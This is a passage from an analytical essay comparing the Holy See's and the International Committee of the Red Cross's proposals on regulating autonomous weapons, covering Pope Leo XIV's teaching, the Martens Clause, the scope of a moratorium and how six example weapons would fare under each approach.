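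Pope Leo XIV's rule on delegating decisions is wider than any of the mission's earlier requests. He ruled out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, according to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that he also wrote that nobody may leave a decision to kill to "opaque or automated processes". An officer who approves a list of targets from software he cannot examine may be doing that, even if no weapon in the attack is autonomous in the ICRC's sense. Leo also required a clear chain of responsibility that leads to an accountable person, and a shared international framework to curb the arms race.

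These passages set a strict moral limit but do not specify a treaty. Leo came closer on 30 October 2026, when he urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move toward a ban, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. The following month, his diplomats made a more limited request in WP.10. The two requests are compatible, since popes can name the goal and leave the drafting to others, but Leo's appeal helps explain why people still list the Holy See as a supporter of a ban.

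### An international organisation for AI

In 2021, Putzer also proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence. It would promote "the fullest possible exchange" of knowledge for peaceful purposes and guarantee every state a right to take part. The wording closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states that give up nuclear weapons keep a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. The mission seems to intend a similar bargain, which might attract poorer countries that fear a weapons treaty would restrict their access to AI.

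Gallagher repeated the idea in 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023), and the mission revived it in WP.10. According to InfoVaticana, the body would oversee the development of autonomous weapons, a much bigger task than exchanging information. Oversight would require some way of inspecting software, but armies guard their targeting software closely, and software is easier to change than a stock of uranium.

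### From pity to law

Mauri sympathises with the Holy See's position but argues that compassion has "at best a moral relevance". A soldier who spares an enemy out of pity acts admirably, but no law obliges him to spare a lawful target, so a machine's inability to feel pity violates no legal duty. Governments that share the moral view may still write it into a treaty, but that view does not show that existing law forbids autonomous weapons.

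The Martens Clause connects the moral argument to law. It keeps people in war under the protection of humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. Jurkovič first cited it by name in August 2018, as a "regulating compass" for the talks. Mauri argues for a stronger reading. The clause mentions established custom separately, so he thinks its references to humanity and conscience would be redundant if they added nothing. What humanity requires has also grown over time, from limiting suffering to protecting human rights and dignity. Until recently, nobody needed to state that a human being must deliberate before killing another, because there was no other way to do it. Mauri thinks autonomous weapons have made this requirement visible, and that one could argue the clause already prohibits autonomous killing without any treaty.

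Lawyers who accept only rules based on state consent can reach the same conclusion by a narrower argument. Customary law normally requires both consistent state practice and a belief among states that the practice is legally required. The jurist Antonio Cassese read the clause as relaxing the first requirement and giving more weight to the second. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 2000, when it held that humanitarian principles may become custom "even where State practice is scant or inconsistent".

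Mauri acknowledges that nobody has ever outlawed a weapon on the basis of the clause alone, and that numerous states denied it was binding when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s. He also accepts that a principle whose content changes with history invites arbitrary readings, as one of his own examples shows. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians. The moral objection to the crossbow protected the social order as well as human life, since Mauri explains that the weapon seemed intolerable partly because it let an untrained peasant kill a knight.

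He hopes that a principled debate in Geneva will overcome these objections. That is optimistic, because even on Cassese's reading, states would have to believe that autonomous killing is already unlawful, and several of the main military powers plainly do not. Balestrero saw evidence of a growing public conscience in an April 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, but one conference is weak evidence for a rule that would bind everyone. The clause is a better argument for making new law. Mauri sees no contradiction in also wanting a treaty, since a clear written rule is more likely to change what armies do. He also admits that his argument does not cover weapons used against objects, because it depends on the target's humanity.

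### A Catholic case for military AI

Catholic teaching can also be used to defend these weapons. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), which Mauri quotes, the Second Vatican Council accepted that governments have a right to legitimate defence once peaceful means are exhausted, and a duty to protect the people in their care. Leo XIV called just war theory "outdated", but Angelus News (2026) reported that he made an exception for self-defence "in the strictest sense". Suppose an invaded country can stop an armoured column with autonomous drones and would otherwise have to send conscripts or shell a town. A Catholic defence minister could reasonably say that refusing the drones would sacrifice people he has a duty to protect. He could add that moral responsibility lies with whoever orders the defence, and that Tomasi himself called reducing the risk to one's own forces "understandable and legitimate".

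Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, takes the opposite view, that a machine without conscience or any understanding of human dignity should never hold the power to kill. By itself, this only restates the disagreement. A better reply starts from the same council document, which also warns that not everything becomes fair between the parties once a war has begun. A just cause does not justify every means, so the minister has to show that he needs a weapon that selects human beings without anyone judging the particular attack, and not just that AI is useful for defence. He often does not need one, because software can detect the column, guide the drones and warn of civilians while an officer chooses the targets.

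The reply is weakest when the invader has jammed the radio links and is using autonomous weapons. An officer then cannot choose each target, and a country that keeps to the rule may lose soldiers or territory as a result. The Holy See responds by asking for a moratorium and a treaty that bind all sides, which would remove the disadvantage if all sides joined. If the invader stays outside, the defender would have to accept any such losses for the sake of a moral limit, and the mission's statements give little guidance on how much it must bear.

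## Where the two positions agree and where they part on a ban

The Holy See and the ICRC agree on the outline of a treaty. Both want it to be binding, to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, to keep force under human control and to set rules for the weapons it leaves legal. Both also use landmines in their arguments. The ICRC took the 1997 landmine treaty as its model. In New York in October 2025, the Holy See (2025) objected that anyone can set off a mine by accident, then extended "the same concern" to weapons without meaningful human control.

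Neither body thinks it is enough to put a person in front of a screen. The ICRC warned in 2021 that faster and more numerous weapons would leave operators less able to understand what they see and to think before acting. According to PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), the Holy See's paper of November 2026, WP.10, similarly cautions that heavy reliance on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgement even where supervision formally exists.

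The Holy See and the ICRC describe good control differently, though. For the ICRC, it comes largely from limits that an outsider could check, such as the type of target, the size of the area, the number of hours and whether an operator can switch the weapon off. In WP.10, the Holy See calls for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", as quoted in Angelus News' *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). "Self-aware" and "responsible" describe the person, not the weapon, and it is hard to see how a treaty could test for them.

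The two positions agree least on the weapons that would stay legal. The ICRC lists restrictions on these weapons, while InfoVaticana's summary of WP.10 says only that the treaty would regulate them.

### What the Holy See means by LAWS

The Holy See's proposal could cover nearly every autonomous weapon in service or very few of them, depending on what it means by LAWS. The term could mean the same as the ICRC's AWS, or only those AWS that operate without meaningful human control or supervision.

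The two readings differ widely because, as the ICRC reports, a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. If supervised weapons don't count as LAWS, a moratorium on LAWS would cover almost nothing in today's arsenals except mines and some munitions that seek targets on their own.

The Holy See's speeches in New York favour the narrow reading. In 2024 it endorsed the UN Secretary-General's call to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems "that function without human control or oversight". The Star reports that António Guterres had attached a second condition, that the weapons also fail to comply with international humanitarian law. In the original sentence, from a July 2023 policy brief, he also asked states to regulate all other autonomous weapons. Endorsing the whole sentence would therefore mean endorsing a two-tier treaty, but the Holy See's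 quotation stopped before the second condition and the request for regulation.

The broad reading of WP.10 is more likely, because the mission wrote the paper for the CCW and, according to InfoVaticana, started from the expert group's final report. The group's chair had said that whether a system counts as LAWS depends on what it can do, so even a supervised weapon counts if it could work alone.

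If the narrow reading is right and the Holy See's ban on LAWS would cover only unsupervised weapons, that ban combined with rules for supervised weapons would come close to the ICRC's two tiers. Two differences would remain. The ICRC could accept an unsupervised munition over empty desert if it destroyed itself after a set time, but the Holy See would forbid it. The ICRC would also prohibit a gun that fires at people by itself while a guard watches with a hand on the switch. The Holy See's ban might not cover that gun, though the mission would probably consider the guard's control too weak to count as supervision.

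The mission could settle the question by saying whether a ship's automatic missile defence, with a sailor watching, is one of the LAWS.

WP.10 also covers software that only advises human decision-makers, which the ICRC left out of its 2025 legal paper. As PCh24.pl reports, WP.10 requires technical support to remain subordinate to human judgement and specific people to answer for each decision, although its proposed ban does not cover such software.

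### A machine that always obeyed the law

If engineers could prove that an autonomous weapon would never produce an unlawful result, the ICRC would object first to saying that the weapon obeys the law. IHL binds people, so the commander using the weapon, not the weapon itself, obeys or breaks the law, and the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to attack. The Holy See more often speaks of decisions passing to machines. *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (Payne, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Leo XIV warned that leaders were increasingly delegating decisions about life and death to machines.

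WP.10 goes further and treats the case as impossible. According to InfoVaticana, it argues that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that no machine can exercise. On this view, a machine might strike the same targets as a conscientious officer without applying the rules. Because the argument is about what it means to apply a rule, improving the machine would not refute it.

Both bodies would reject an autonomous weapon aimed at people, however sophisticated its software. The ICRC objects on ethical grounds, and the Holy See rejected even a working "ethical governor" in 2014. They are more likely to disagree about weapons aimed at objects. The ICRC accepts lawful use of these within strict limits, but the Holy See argues that a person must judge before another person dies, and that argument applies equally to people inside the object.

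The ICRC has noticed this difficulty. A footnote to its 2021 background paper cites an earlier study, published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which said that ethical concerns could also arise over inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. The same footnote quotes the ICRC's 2018 report on ethics, which said these concerns might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. None of the three recommendations distinguishes between objects on that basis.

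A state could expose this disagreement, which no experiment would settle, by proposing to lift the prohibition for any weapon that met an agreed standard of accuracy. Someone who objects only to the risk of unlawful killing could accept that clause, but someone who objects that no person made a judgment about the victim could not. The Holy See would clearly refuse. The ICRC probably would too, since the prohibition it drafted in August 2026 applies "in all circumstances".

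### Accidental casualties and unpredictable effects

Besides weapons that target people, the Holy See would prohibit LAWS "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted by Catholic Culture, while the ICRC would prohibit unpredictable ones. Each rule covers weapons that the other does not. A well-tested munition used over a crowded district would predictably kill bystanders, so it breaks only the Holy See's rule. An unpredictable swarm attacking crewless boats far out at sea breaks only the ICRC's, since there may be nobody within miles.

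Taken alone, the Holy See's clause probably covers more in practice, because armies mostly fight where there are people. It is also stricter than existing law, because it omits the proportionality test, under which an attack may lawfully kill some civilians. The ICRC achieves a similar result in towns with a different rule, which keeps the autonomous weapons it would not ban away from civilians altogether.

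The Holy See's clause is harder to apply to soldiers, because it refers to "human" casualties rather than civilian ones. A munition that works properly may kill the technicians beside a radar. In ordinary English those deaths are not accidental, because the attacker expects them. But Thomas Aquinas, writing about self-defence, called whatever lies outside a person's intention accidental, and an attacker may intend only to destroy the radar. If the mission meant "accidental" in this older sense, which it has given no sign of doing, its clause covers most attacks on crewed equipment.

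Both prohibitions also need a threshold. In InfoVaticana's Spanish summary, the Holy See's prohibition covers systems that "can" cause accidental victims, which is much looser than "can be expected to" and would include almost any explosive weapon. For the ICRC's prohibition, an expert interviewed by Defense One (2021) predicted that the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". To make the two rules comparable, the Holy See would have to specify how likely a casualty must be and whether combatants count, and the ICRC would have to specify how well a user must be able to predict a strike.

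### The moratorium

The ICRC's 2021 recommendations do not call for a moratorium. The ICRC welcomed national moratoria alongside a treaty, but these would cover only developing or buying the weapons. The Holy See wants a moratorium in all states that also covers using them, and in February 2026 its representative said it should begin immediately (Altieri, 2026, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*).

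Under the broad reading of LAWS, a moratorium would require navies to switch off their automatic missile defences, and tank crews to switch off the systems that shoot down incoming rockets, until the talks ended. No navy at war would agree to that, and it is unclear whether the Holy See wants it. A moratorium that broad would also suspend the military practice on which the ICRC based its proposed limits. A moratorium on the narrow reading would be easier for armies to accept because it would stop much less.

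It is also unclear when the moratorium would end. Archbishop Gallagher asked in 2023 for one "pending the conclusion of negotiations". If the talks produce only a declaration, or nothing, the moratorium could lapse when they end or continue indefinitely, which would amount to a full ban. An exemption for existing defensive systems and a rule for failed talks would remove most of the uncertainty.

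The ICRC's recommendations do not rule out a moratorium, but the organization has worked to get negotiations started instead. In a working paper for the annual meeting of the CCW parties, the ICRC (2025) agreed with 39 of the parties that the expert group's draft was ready, and urged talks on a binding treaty as early as possible in 2026.

### Six weapons under the three approaches

A full ban would permanently forbid all six weapons in the table. The Holy See's moratorium would suspend all six if LAWS is defined broadly. Both the ICRC's rules and the treaty that the Holy See wants after the moratorium would treat some of the six weapons differently from others.

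| Weapon | ICRC's rules | Holy See's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allow it within limits | Probably allows it, under rules yet to come |
| Radar-hunting munition over desert | Allow it within limits | Unclear if people operate the radar on site |
| The same munition over a city | Forbid this use | Forbids this use if it can be expected to kill or injure people by accident |
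| Drone that attacks crewed tanks | Allow it within limits | Unclear |
| Sentry gun that fires at people | Prohibit it | Prohibits it |
| Self-learning swarm | Very probably prohibit it | Depends on its targets and on who is nearby |

The ship's gun is the easiest to accept, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature with nobody aboard, and the gun fires for only seconds while the crew watches. The ICRC's rule on civilians could still be a problem. The ICRC gives the high seas far from shipping lanes as an example of a suitable place, but warships also need protection in busy straits and harbours. The ICRC has not said whether a crew should switch the gun off there.

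The ICRC would allow the radar-hunting munition over the desert, within its usual limits on area, duration and supervision. It would allow this even with technicians at the radar, because the target profile describes radio emissions, not people. For the Holy See, the answer depends on whether the technicians' deaths would be accidental. Both would forbid the same munition over a city. Inspectors could not tell from the hardware whether an army was complying, so they would need records of where the army had used the munition and for how long.

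In August 2026 the ICRC listed tanks among the military objectives by nature and made no exception for those with crews. Its 2021 paper had contrasted weapons that target people directly with weapons that target *unmanned* objects such as missiles, which left the status of crewed tanks unclear. The Holy See has not said whether an autonomous drone may attack a crewed tank. Its wording suggests that the drone may, since it searches for a tank and not for a human being, but the reasons it gives for a ban suggest otherwise, since nobody judges whether the particular people inside should die. This is the most serious gap in the Holy See's proposal, because many of an army's main targets have people in them.

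The Holy See and the ICRC agree that the sentry gun should be banned. The ICRC's draft would make it illegal even with a guard ready to stop it, because a person's presence triggers it. If the guard has to authorise each shot, the gun is no longer an autonomous weapon and the ICRC's prohibition does not apply. The Holy See would presumably still ask how carefully the guard was judging each shot.

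The ICRC concludes that a complex swarm driven by machine learning would "likely be indiscriminate by nature". Existing law would then already forbid using it, even against tanks in an empty desert. The Holy See's 2026 prohibition would not cover a swarm that neither targets people nor endangers bystanders. Its 2016 conditions for human control would exclude the swarm because they require the operator to know everything the machine might do. However, the mission has not said whether those conditions belong in the treaty.

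### Documented contacts between the two bodies

The two bodies attended the same meetings, but there is little other direct evidence of contact between them on this subject. Glatz, in *Vatican official*, gives the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon in the middle of her account of Archbishop Jurkovič's November 2018 speech, but she does not say outright that he quoted it. If he did, the Holy See was using the term LAWS in the broad sense that year.

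The Holy See and the ICRC are also linked through the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In October 2023 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged states to conclude a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Holy See supported that deadline in 2024 and 2025. But its 2024 statement cited a policy brief by Guterres that predates the joint appeal, so the citation shows agreement with him, not contact with the ICRC.

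Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), and called the November Review Conference the clearest path to a decision to negotiate. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. WP.10, dated the next day, asked states to show political will "before it is too late", as Payne reports.

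None of the Holy See statements quoted above replies to the ICRC's 2021 recommendations, and none is a joint statement or mentions a joint event. Monsignor Putzer addressed the CCW seven months after the ICRC published its position, but he asked for a moratorium, which the ICRC had not recommended. The Holy See began to speak of both prohibitions and restrictions in 2024. By then Guterres had also called for both, so the dates do not show that the Holy See took the idea from the ICRC.
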